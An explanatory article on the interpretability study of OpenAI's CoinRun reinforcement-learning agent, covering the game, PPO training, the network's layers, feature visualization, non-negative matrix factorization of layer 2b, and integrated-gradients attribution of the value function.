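# Feature Visualization and Attribution in OpenAI's CoinRun Agent

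## What was the CoinRun agent, and how did it see the game?

The CoinRun agent is a small neural network that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied what the network recognised in the game's images and how that affected its play. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects in one of its layers, and measured how much each object raised or lowered the network's estimate of its own success. They then edited the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to blind it to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left, and the edited agents died from those hazards far more often. They also conjectured that features people can interpret tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough.

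Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah published the article in November 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal of machine learning research. They studied an agent that learns from reward because such systems seem likely to end up in influential uses, where people will need to know how they can fail. These systems also pose problems for interpretability methods that image classifiers do not. Other researchers later moved the coin away from the end of the level and found that the same agent ignored it.

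### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how well an agent handles levels it hasn't seen before (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). An agent that trains on a fixed set of levels can memorise them, so CoinRun uses a program to generate each level from one of 2³² possible random seeds. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

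In every level, the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. In each timestep, the agent receives one image and takes one action. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. The average episode lasts 100 steps, according to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's public announcement of the game.

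Buzzsaws are a stationary hazard. Enemies move left and right and come in several designs, all of which leave white trails. Some levels have chasms with lava at the bottom. Boxes are harmless, because the character can run past them or land on top. The rest of the level is walls, floors and platforms. The character appears in one of several colours. The generator mainly varies the layout, so an agent repeatedly meets the same few kinds of object in new arrangements.

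At each step the agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels, less sharp than the one a human player sees and centred on the character. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 12,288 numbers in all. A still image cannot show how fast the character is moving, and a player who does not know that will misjudge jumps. Cobbe and Klimov's team therefore painted two small grey squares into the top left corner of every image. The left square shows horizontal speed, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right. The right square shows vertical speed, with black for falling and white for rising. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents also learn adequately if they instead receive several recent frames at once or have a memory, but that they learn fastest with the squares. The enemies' trails presumably help in a similar way, by showing which way an enemy is heading.

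The agent can take nine actions. Left and right change the character's horizontal speed, and still have some effect in mid-air. Up makes the character jump, but only after the next action that is not up. Two diagonal actions combine up with left or right. Down cancels a jump if it comes immediately after up, and also steps the character down from a box. A, B and C do nothing. The original game had only one action that did nothing, and the researchers' copy has two more because they added buttons for use in other games.

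### What the agent learned to output

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody labelled coins or buzzsaws for it, so any detectors the network developed for such objects arose because they helped, directly or indirectly, to predict or obtain the reward.

For each image the network produces two kinds of output. The policy gives a probability to each of the nine actions, and the agent draws its next action at random from those probabilities. The value function is a forecast of reward. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, define it as the expected sum of future discounted rewards:

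V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the current state of the game, rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and E averages over the ways play could go under the current policy. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In CoinRun, nearly every term of that sum is zero. If the coin counts as a reward of 1 and the agent reaches it T steps from now, the sum is γᵀ. If the agent never reaches it, the sum is 0. The value function is therefore the chance of success, discounted for the time it will take. With the agent's discount factor of 0.999, certain success 100 steps away has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The value is about 0.951 at 50 steps and 0.606 at 500.

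The value function is usually described as the agent's chance of reaching the coin, which is fairly accurate over short distances but less so over long ones. A 95% chance of reaching a coin 50 steps away gives a value of 0.904, almost the same as a certain coin 100 steps away. An object on the screen can therefore raise the value function because it makes success more likely or because it is a sign that the end is near, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

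Algorithms that train a policy and a value function together go by the name actor-critic, the policy being the actor and the value function the critic. Hilton's team used one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It alternates between playing and learning. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares what happened at each step with what the value function had forecast:

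δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the value stands at 0.90, the character jumps, and the value of the next image is 0.80 because a buzzsaw now lies underneath. No reward has arrived, so δ is 0.999 × 0.80 − 0.90, or about −0.10, and the jump looks like a mistake. One step is a noisy basis for judging an action, so the algorithm adds in the errors of the following steps with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

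For CoinRun, λ is 0.95, so each later error counts about 5% less than the one before. The total, Â, estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the agent forecast. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

What distinguishes PPO is a brake on this last step. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The algorithm maximises the average of

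min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once an update has made a good action more probable by the fraction ε, pushing further brings no gain, so one lucky stretch of play cannot overturn the whole policy. Schulman and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for ε on simulated robot tasks, and 0.2 did best. When the policy and the value function share a network, as they do here, the quantity to maximise has two more terms. One penalises the squared error of the value forecast. The other is a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, which helps the agent to go on exploring.

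Both outputs therefore draw on the same inner layers, and a coin detector in those layers is available to both. But the value function doesn't affect what the agent does after training, and deleting that output would leave the agent's play unchanged. Showing that coins raise the value function explains the agent's forecast, but explaining its choices takes a further argument.

### From image to action

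The network's first layers are convolutional, meaning that each one slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The final number is an activation, the output of one unit of the network for a given image. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, its activations form a map of where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Each map is called a channel, so a layer with 32 filters produces 32 channels.

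Between convolutions, pooling layers shrink the maps by merging each block of two by two activations into one. After the last pooling come three dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. The layers run in this order:

| Layer | Operation | Size of output (height × width × channels) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour image | 64 × 64 × 3 |
| 1a | 7 × 7 convolution | 64 × 64 × 16 |
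| | Pooling | 32 × 32 × 16 |
| 2a | 5 × 5 convolution | 32 × 32 × 32 |
| 2b | 5 × 5 convolution | 32 × 32 × 32 |
| | Pooling | 16 × 16 × 32 |
| 3a | 5 × 5 convolution | 16 × 16 × 32 |
| | Pooling | 8 × 8 × 32 |
| 4a | 5 × 5 convolution | 8 × 8 × 32 |
| | Pooling | 4 × 4 × 32 |
| Dense 1 | Fully connected | 256 |
| Dense 2 | Fully connected | 512 |
| Dense 3 | Fully connected | 10 |

One of the ten final numbers is the value function's output, and the other nine are scores for the actions. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

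The sizes in the table assume that each convolution pads its input with zeros so that the output map is as large as the input map. The published list of layers does not mention padding, but the network almost certainly used it. Without padding, a 7 × 7 filter would shrink a map 64 pixels wide to 58, and each later 5 × 5 filter would reduce the width by another four positions. By layer 4a the map would be three or four positions wide, too small for a 5 × 5 filter. With padding, layer 2b has 32 × 32 positions and 32 channels, or 32,768 activations per image.

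The object detectors appeared in layer 2b, and the layer's position in the network suggests why it could detect objects. Because of the filters and the first pooling, each unit in layer 2b depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the image's area. That is large enough to contain a coin or a buzzsaw and some of its surroundings. Patch size cannot fully explain the detectors, though, and Hilton's team looked for the rest of the explanation in the variety of the training levels.

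The design started from a network in the IMPALA paper, which Cobbe and colleagues had already found to generalise better on CoinRun than an older and simpler one. Hilton and colleagues altered it to make the result easier to interpret, while trying not to lose noticeable performance:

- They used fewer convolutional layers and more dense ones, to give the network more room for processing that is not visual. By the sizes above, the dense layers hold roughly 268,000 of the network's 360,000 or so weights.
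- They removed the residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Without them, all information has to pass through every layer, so a researcher who examines one layer is not missing a signal that went round it.
- They made the pooling blocks sit side by side. When blocks overlap, some positions belong to more blocks than others, and this stamps a grid pattern on the gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each activation.
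- They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a block, with L2 pooling, which combines the squares of all four and takes a square root. Under max pooling the gradient goes to a single winner and jumps when another activation overtakes it. L2 pooling changes smoothly.

The number of convolutional layers seemed to make the most difference. Hilton and colleagues report that the agent has 5, compared with 12 in the deeper design. (Espeholt and colleagues count 15 in their large network, and the figure of 12 probably leaves out the three convolutions that no residual connection bypasses.) In the deeper design, the features that identify objects were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. With five layers, the object features were concentrated in layer 2b. The agent is thus somewhat easier to interpret than an off-the-shelf network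 playing the same game would have been, because its makers chose its architecture with interpretation in mind.

The smaller network also seemed to need a larger training batch to match the performance of the bigger one. Hilton's team kept the standard CoinRun settings for PPO but doubled both the number of parallel workers and the number of copies of the game that each worker ran. Going by the standard figures of 8 workers and 32 copies, that makes 1,024 games at once. Each game ran for 256 steps between updates, so every round of learning used about 262,000 steps of play. The small network had more difficulty in a later project with another game, Heist. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, reports that the five-layer network failed to learn Heist from the usual few hundred levels, which are enough for the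 full IMPALA network, but succeeded with an unlimited supply of levels.

### How well it played

The agent trained for around 2 billion timesteps, about eight times as long as in the original CoinRun experiments. At 100 steps per episode, that is roughly 20 million levels, nearly all of them new to the agent.

The finished agent fails on around 1 level in 200. In a separate run of 10,000 levels, used as the baseline for the editing experiments, it failed 73, or about 1 in 140. Both rates are better than those of the earlier agents trained by Cobbe and colleagues. Their IMPALA agents, trained on unlimited levels, failed about 1 test level in 60, and their agents with the simpler network failed 1 in 10. The finished agent's much longer training may account for most of the improvement, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the redesign. They do suggest that making the network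 easier to interpret did not greatly reduce the agent's skill.

The agent has no memory, so each decision depends only on the current image, and the network retains nothing about an obstacle that has left the view. Hilton's team chose this design so that they would never have to visualise several frames at once. It also makes a decision easier to explain, because one small image contains all the information the network had.

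### Two versions of the game, and what the researchers released

CoinRun has two versions, and the agent learned on the older one. Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, included a revised version in Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The Procgen version leaves out the grey velocity squares, which they say makes the game "significantly more difficult", and it has 15 actions so that all 16 games can share one set of controls. Otherwise the two versions look much alike. The later experiment with the moved coin used a game based on the Procgen version, so the agent saw images without the usual velocity squares as well as a coin in an unfamiliar place.

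Hilton's team released the weights of the agent, along with those of the edited agents, agents trained on limited numbers of levels, and agents for all 16 Procgen games. They also published interactive displays for every convolutional layer and the code behind them. According to the index Ecosyste.ms, the code repository dates from 14 November 2020 and has the permissive MIT licence. The visualisation and attribution functions are in Lucid, a library for neural network interpretability whose repository, according to Ecosyste.ms, is archived and has not changed since February 2023. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues have also archived the code of the original game, which requires version 1.12 of the machine learning library TensorFlow. Repeating the work today requires some old software, but the agent is still available, and outsiders have run tests on it that its makers did not.

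## What images do the network's channels respond to?

Layer 2b has 32 channels, and a researcher can't tell from the weights which of them, if any, detects coins. Finding out requires images that make a given channel respond strongly. A program can build such an image from scratch, changing the pixels until the channel responds, or search for one among images from real games. Both approaches are called feature visualization. Hilton's team put considerable effort into the first approach, with almost no success. Searching images from real games let them identify the object detectors that the rest of their study relies on.

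### Building an image from noise

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the images. Gradient-based feature visualization reverses this, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image. Let a(x) be the activation of one unit when the network receives the image x. The program looks for the image that makes a(x) as large as possible, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard rule for getting there:

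x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

In CoinRun, that means the following steps:

1. Fill a 64 by 64 image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the chosen activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, ∂a/∂x. For each of the image's 12,288 numbers, this gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly.
4. Change every number by its gradient times a small step size, η, and return to step 2.

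The program stops when the activation has almost stopped rising. The final image is usually only a local maximum, meaning that no small change would raise the activation, though a very different image might produce a higher one.

The method is useful mainly because it can separate what causes a channel's response from what merely appears alongside the cause. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so real images of coins often contain walls too, and a viewer can't tell which one the channel detects. An image built from noise should contain a wall only if the wall itself raises the channel's activation.

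Nothing in the optimisation keeps the image looking like the game. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), plain optimisation often produces fine, high-frequency patterns much like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. The usual remedy is to transform the image at random between steps, for example by shifting it a few pixels, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the channel after the change.

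Hilton's team applied the method to their agent and to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the first layer and a middle layer of each network, they built images to activate the central unit of each of the first three channels. They jittered the images by up to 2 pixels for the first layer and up to 8 for the middle layer. The first-layer images from the two networks were comparable. In the middle layer, GoogLeNet gave recognisable patterns, but the agent's layer 2b gave featureless clouds of colour.

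The first layer is a much easier case because a unit there is a weighted sum of pixels. While the unit is active, its gradient is those weights, so the method roughly draws the filter. Further optimisation pushes pixel values with positive weights towards their maximum and those with negative weights towards zero, which would produce extreme colours (black, white, or a fully saturated red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta). The clouds from the deeper layers also tended towards such colours in the middle. But a unit in layer 2b is not a simple weighted sum of pixels, and Hilton's team left open where the extreme colours come from.

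### Atari agents had given similar trouble

Two groups had already tried the method on agents that play Atari games, with mixed results. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released trained agents for 55 games and connected them to Lucid, the interpretability library that Hilton's team also used. They started from four noisy frames of 84 by 84 pixels, because these agents see four frames at once, and relied mostly on jitter to keep the images clean.

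Some of the images were readable. Such and colleagues built one for an output unit of an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm to play Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. It seemed to show submarine positions and the seabed. Images for the outputs of an agent trained with DQN, the older algorithm that Rainbow builds on, showed nothing comparable. In Freeway, one hidden unit of a Rainbow agent appeared to respond to the lanes of the road. For other units, the researchers could not tell what the image meant until they looked at real frames. One of these units responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

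Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) were more pessimistic in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The images they optimised for a DQN agent looked nothing like the game. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels didn't help, nor did blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling or cropping. They concluded that the agent's visual features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct a meaningful frame.

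Rupprecht and colleagues solved this by training a second network to generate game frames, using 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, and searching only among the images this generator can produce. The frames were readable enough to expose a flaw in the agent. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface when its oxygen runs low, so low oxygen should favour the "up" action. But when they generated frames that maximised the agent's estimate for each action, they found low oxygen in the frames for every action. They then watched the agent play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

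A generator introduces errors of its own. A standard one tended to leave out the tiny ball in Pong, and an agent that saw only its reconstructions scored −8, against 14 on the real frames. When Rupprecht and colleagues gave more weight to the pixels that mattered to the agent, the score rose to 4. It returned to 14 once they also trained the generator to produce frames that gave the same agent outputs as the real ones. In another game, Q*bert, their improved generator still reduced the score from 64 to 31. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that, with methods of this kind, it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator. Hilton's team similarly counted dependence on a second, distorting model among the things that can make an explanation untrustworthy.

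### Four attempts to repair the method

Hilton's team kept the basic method and varied it in four ways.

The researchers first tried larger and smaller jitter. Rotating and scaling the image were less suitable because CoinRun never shows the agent a tilted or enlarged level, so there is no reason to expect the agent's detectors to work on one.

Next they tried to suppress the extreme colours by penalising the squared activations of the first layer. The patch of extreme colour shrank, but what remained was no easier to read.

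They also tried maximising other quantities. One was the caricature objective, which is the dot product between a new image's activations and those of a reference image. Maximising it should exaggerate whatever the layer responds to in the reference image, and on other networks this is often one of the easiest visualizations to get working. They also tried maximising combinations of channels instead of single ones.

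The last attempt was to retrain the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated sprites (the small pictures that represent objects), so that it would see a wider range of shapes and colours. The researchers also added noise to the images, both independently for each pixel and in correlated patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it.

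None of this noticeably improved the visualizations. Many of the same channels had a fairly clear meaning on real images, so a lack of meaningful features can't be the whole explanation. Hilton's team think the visualizations fail because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent that only sees a handful of sprites doesn't need to learn the shape of a coin if some small arrangement of coloured pixels occurs in coins and nowhere else. This shortcut is reliable within the game, but an optimiser can choose any image, and many images contain those pixels, or something that affects the filters in the same way, without looking like a coin.

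This is plausible, and close to what Rupprecht's group concluded about Atari, but Hilton's team did not test it directly. The retraining experiment counts slightly against it, since randomly generated sprites should have made pixel shortcuts harder to use. They reply that simple shortcuts are enough even in the modified game. That may well be right, but an independent measure of how much visual skill a game requires would make it more convincing. They also suggest that the gradient may cause the failure, because it has to pass back through the earlier layers before it reaches the image, and they connect the failure to their wider conjecture about varied training.

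### Collecting real images instead

The alternative is to run the network on images from real games and keep the ones that activate a channel most, which are called dataset examples. Such and colleagues had also used them. While watching a film of one Seaquest agent's activations, they noticed a unit that seemed to follow the submarine, and the image patches that activated it most all contained the submarine.

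Before the search, Hilton's team added a step that uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to look for combinations of channels in layer 2b that tend to be active together, instead of examining the layer's 32 channels one at a time.

The researchers sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play, spacing them out, presumably to avoid long runs of near-identical frames. For each image, layer 2b produces 32 activations, one per channel, at each of its 32 × 32 positions. The researchers put these activations in a table with one row for each position in each image and one column per channel. With 3,000 images, the table would have 3,000 × 1,024 rows, or about 3 million. The table doesn't record which positions were neighbours, so NMF can use only which channels are active together at a single position, not how the positions are arranged in the image.

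Call this table A. NMF approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a pattern, a list of 32 numbers giving the strength of each channel. Each row of W gives the amount of every pattern at one position in one image. The researcher chooses the number of patterns, and an algorithm then searches for the W and H, with no negative entries, that most closely reproduce A.

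A small case with three channels and three positions works out exactly. Suppose the activations are (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). Two patterns, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), are enough to rebuild all three rows:

(2, 0, 1) = 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 0 × (0, 1, 0)

(4, 0, 2) = 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 0 × (0, 1, 0)

(0, 3, 0) = 0 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0)

The first and third channels always fire together in a ratio of two to one, so NMF treats them as a single feature. The second channel fires alone and becomes a feature by itself. The first feature has strengths 1, 2 and 0 at the three positions, so its best example is the second position, and the program would display the piece of the image found there. (The scale is arbitrary. Doubling a pattern and halving its strengths gives the same table.)

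NMF uses only non-negative numbers, which suits this network because its convolutional layers never output negative values. This constraint also tends to make the patterns easier to interpret, because they can only be added together. If they could also be subtracted, a feature might mean "wall, minus some platform, plus some coin".

In the real data, most of the patterns were close to "one-hot", meaning one channel had nearly all the weight, like (0, 1, 0) in the example. NMF was therefore mainly picking out individual channels rather than combinations of them. This suggests that many of layer 2b's detectors are in separate channels, which makes the agent easier to interpret.

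### The sixteen features

Hilton's team reduced layer 2b to 16 patterns. For each one they displayed patches from the images and positions where it was strongest, with a limit on the number of examples from any one position so that the patches would not all look alike. They then wrote the labels by hand:

| Kind of thing | Labels |
|---|---|
| Coin, hazards and moving characters | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right |
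| Walls and platforms | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step; left end of platform (two features); right end of platform (two features) |
| Boxes | Left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Edges of the screen and speed | Velocity info or left edge of screen; top/right edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |

Most of the features respond to the layout of the level, which makes sense because choosing where to run and land is most of what the agent does. Several respond to the left side of an object, which the character reaches first as it runs to the right.

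Some labels are less certain than others. Four contain an "or", and one of those also ends in a question mark. Two pairs of features have identical labels, and the patches don't show how the features in each pair differ. No feature is labelled as enemies moving left, although they are one of the main dangers. Layer 2b does represent them, because a feature for them appeared when Hilton's team applied NMF to attributions, which reflect how much an activation affects the network's output. NMF on plain activations favours whatever accounts for a lot of activity, including a lot of scenery.

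### When a feature's meaning depends on position

CoinRun images have a much more rigid layout than photographs, in which a dog can appear almost anywhere. The character is always in the centre, and the two grey velocity squares are always in the top left corner. A filter that is useful for finding coins applies the same weights to the velocity squares, so it may respond to them too.

To catch such cases, Hilton's team made a spatially aware version of the display. For each position, they find the image in which the feature is strongest at that position and put the patch from that image there. Together, the patches form a mosaic in the shape of the game screen. The team limits how often the same image can appear, to keep the mosaic varied. Patches are more transparent where even the strongest response is weak.

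The mosaic for the coin feature is mostly transparent on the left because the coin is always to the right of the character, so it never appears in the left half of the image. The top left corner of the mosaic shows white squares because the feature also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it is white, which means full speed to the right.

The "coin" feature detects coins in one part of the image and speed in another. The network's first dense layer has separate weights for different regions of the image, so it can treat a response in the corner as speed and a response further right as a coin. But a researcher who sees the feature active could easily conclude that the agent has spotted a coin, even when the feature is responding to speed. If all the strongest examples happened to be coins, an ordinary display of the top patches might never show that the feature also detects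 speed.

### How far can the examples be trusted?

Hilton later pointed out a more general weakness in relying on example patches, when commenting on the experiment with the moved coin. Every example patch for the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contains a buzzsaw, but during actual play the feature often fires on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

A feature's top examples can be misleading because they are the most extreme cases. Suppose that a platform adds 1.0 to a feature's activation and a buzzsaw adds 0.2, so that the two together produce 1.2. With thousands of images to choose from, all the top examples will contain both objects. A viewer would probably call the feature a buzzsaw detector, since buzzsaws are more eye-catching, even though the buzzsaw supplies only a sixth of the response. As Hilton noted, the same could be true of coins, so a feature that gives them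 only a small weight might still have a coin in most of its top examples.

Networks that process text show a similar effect. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle, but it also fires more weakly on a "shuttle" unrelated to space and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The paper describes this as common, with a clear focus in the strongest examples and more noise in the weaker ones. The buzzsaw case shows that the effect also occurs in CoinRun, but these language features come from a different kind of model, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

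Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain mathematically why a search for images that strongly activate a feature tends to narrow to a few. Suppose each image in a collection receives a weight proportional to exp(βs), where s is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly the search favours high values. For three images with activations of 10, 9 and 8, a β of 1 gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a β of 5 gives the top image more than 99%. Displaying only the highest activations is like searching with a very large β. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that in practice such a display often shows only a few extreme prototypes that don't represent the feature's usual behaviour.

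They also criticise synthesised images. An optimiser finds the single best image, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the best point can be quite unlike a typical one. Similarly, if a bent penny lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 600. The penalties that researchers add to make images look natural also affect what appears in them. Zhou and colleagues asked four people to rate images for 100 features of a modern vision network on a scale from 1 to 4, without telling them which method had made each image. Images from a recent optimisation method averaged 1.92, and images from the group's own method, which uses a generator to stay close to natural photographs, averaged 2.92. The comparison did not include real patches.

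Gradient-based visualization is less reliable than it looks, even on photographs, where it is supposed to work. Görgün and colleagues generated images to represent ImageNet classes, using a common classifier called ResNet50 to guide the optimisation, and then had the same network classify them. It assigned only 21% of the images from the standard method to the intended class, and 29% of those from a newer method. When they instead optimised the images so that their internal activations matched the statistics of real photographs, the figure rose to 99.9%. The better synthesised images therefore depend heavily on information from real ones.

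Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied Inception-V1, another name for the GoogLeNet design that Hilton's team used for comparison. They built an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs of that class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The result doesn't transfer directly to the work of Hilton's team, who visualised units in a middle layer rather than whole classes. But it weakens the case for treating the GoogLeNet visualisations as a success and the CoinRun ones as a failure. The GoogLeNet images are easier to recognise, but they may not accurately show how the network handles photographs.

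Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong extra assumptions about a network, the images that maximise and minimise a unit can't guarantee even a rough prediction of its response to a new image, such as whether it will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such images mislead in practice. The same reasoning seems to apply to the top examples from a dataset, which also produce responses at one end of a unit's range.

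A stronger response does not necessarily produce a clearer picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity, starting from noise several times. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image with the highest predicted activity was not the one that looked most like a face. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye, which is sensible but allows the researcher's expectations to influence the choice.

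Dataset examples were still the better choice for this agent, if only because they gave readable results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also cites research in which real examples helped people understand image networks more than synthesised ones did. It adds that realism can be a limitation, because a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue. A similar problem arises in CoinRun. If the agent recognises coins by a few pixels, a patch from a real game will show the whole coin, often with a wall beside it, but not which pixels mattered.

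Looking at a feature's weak and middling responses as well as its strongest can easily fix some of these problems in part. The interactive displays that Hilton's team published allow this because they follow each feature through whole episodes of play, where the platforms without buzzsaws show up. Separating the coin from the wall is harder and requires changing the game or the network, since the two nearly always appear together in ordinary levels.

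## How does attribution show which objects raise or lower the agent's estimate of success?

The example patches show what makes a feature in layer 2b fire, but a feature can fire strongly without affecting the network's output. Hilton's team used attribution, which divides an output of the network among the activations that produced it, to measure how much a coin or a buzzsaw changes the agent's estimate of success. They call positive shares of the value function "good news", because they raise the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin, and negative shares "bad news".

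### Dividing the value among activations

Attribution methods usually divide an output among the pixels of the image. Hilton's team divided it among the activations of layer 2b instead, because that layer has detectors for whole objects, and a coin is easier to reason about than a patch of yellow pixels. The method treats the network as two parts. The layers up to and including 2b turn an image x into activations, A(x), and the later layers, F, turn those activations into the value:

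V(x) = F(A(x))

Each of the 32,768 activations in A(x) then receives a share of the value. The simplest way to set the shares is to multiply each activation by the gradient of the value with respect to it:

share of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ

This would be exact if F added up the activations with fixed weights. In a real network the gradient changes as the activations grow, and this formula uses only the gradient at the end point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of the error this can cause. A function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the output of 1, even though it is the function's only input.

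Their solution, integrated gradients, is the method that Hilton's team used. It turns up all the activations together, from zero to their actual values, and averages the gradient over the whole journey:

share of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

Here a is the full set of activations, A(x), and α is the fraction of the way from zero.

An invented value function with only two activations shows the difference. Let a be the activation of a coin detector and b that of an enemy detector, and let

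F = 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.1ab

The coin raises the value, and the enemy lowers it only when a coin is present. In a frame with a = 1 and b = 2, the value is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5. The value is also 0.5 when both activations are zero, so the two shares should add up to 0.

The gradient for the coin is 0.2 − 0.1b, which is 0 in this frame, and the gradient for the enemy is −0.1a, or −0.1. Gradient times activation gives 0 for the coin and −0.2 for the enemy. These sum to −0.2, even though the value has not changed.

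With integrated gradients, the coin's activation is α and the enemy's is 2α at a fraction α of the way from zero to their final values. The coin's gradient is then 0.2 − 0.2α, which falls from 0.2 to 0 and averages 0.1. Multiplying by the coin's activation of 1 gives it a share of +0.1. The enemy's gradient is −0.1α, which averages −0.05, and multiplying by its activation of 2 gives it a share of −0.1. The two shares sum to 0, which is the correct total.

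| Method | Coin | Enemy | Sum (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | +0.09 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

The sum comes out right for any F that is smooth enough, which includes ordinary networks. As α grows, the value F(αa) changes at a rate that the chain rule gives as

d/dα F(αa) = Σ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa)

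Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(a) − F(0), on the left and the sum of all the shares on the right. Since F(a) is V(x), the shares add up to V(x) − F(0). This property is usually called completeness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats it as what gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. If a coin's share is +0.03, it accounts for three percentage points of the difference between V(x) and F(0).

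A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point of the path, so Hilton's team used ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These average 0.55 instead of 0.5, so they are weighted towards the end of the path, which causes the small errors in the last row of the table. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, and they advise checking that the shares add up. Hilton's team used fewer steps and don't report how far off the totals were on real frames. In the invented example, taking the points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on would have removed the error without any extra computation. The error is probably minor for a display that shows which objects matter most, though it could reverse the sign of a share that is close to zero.

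### The choice of baseline and path

The shares explain only the difference between the value and F(0), the value that the later layers produce when layer 2b outputs nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the shares divide up the whole output. The CoinRun baseline doesn't meet this condition, because F(0) is of the same order as the agent's average value. I think this is more a convenience than a fault, because with a baseline near the average, the shares show roughly why a frame looks better or worse than usual. If the baseline output were near zero, the shares would have to add up to a large positive number whenever the agent was doing well, and negative shares would be harder to see.

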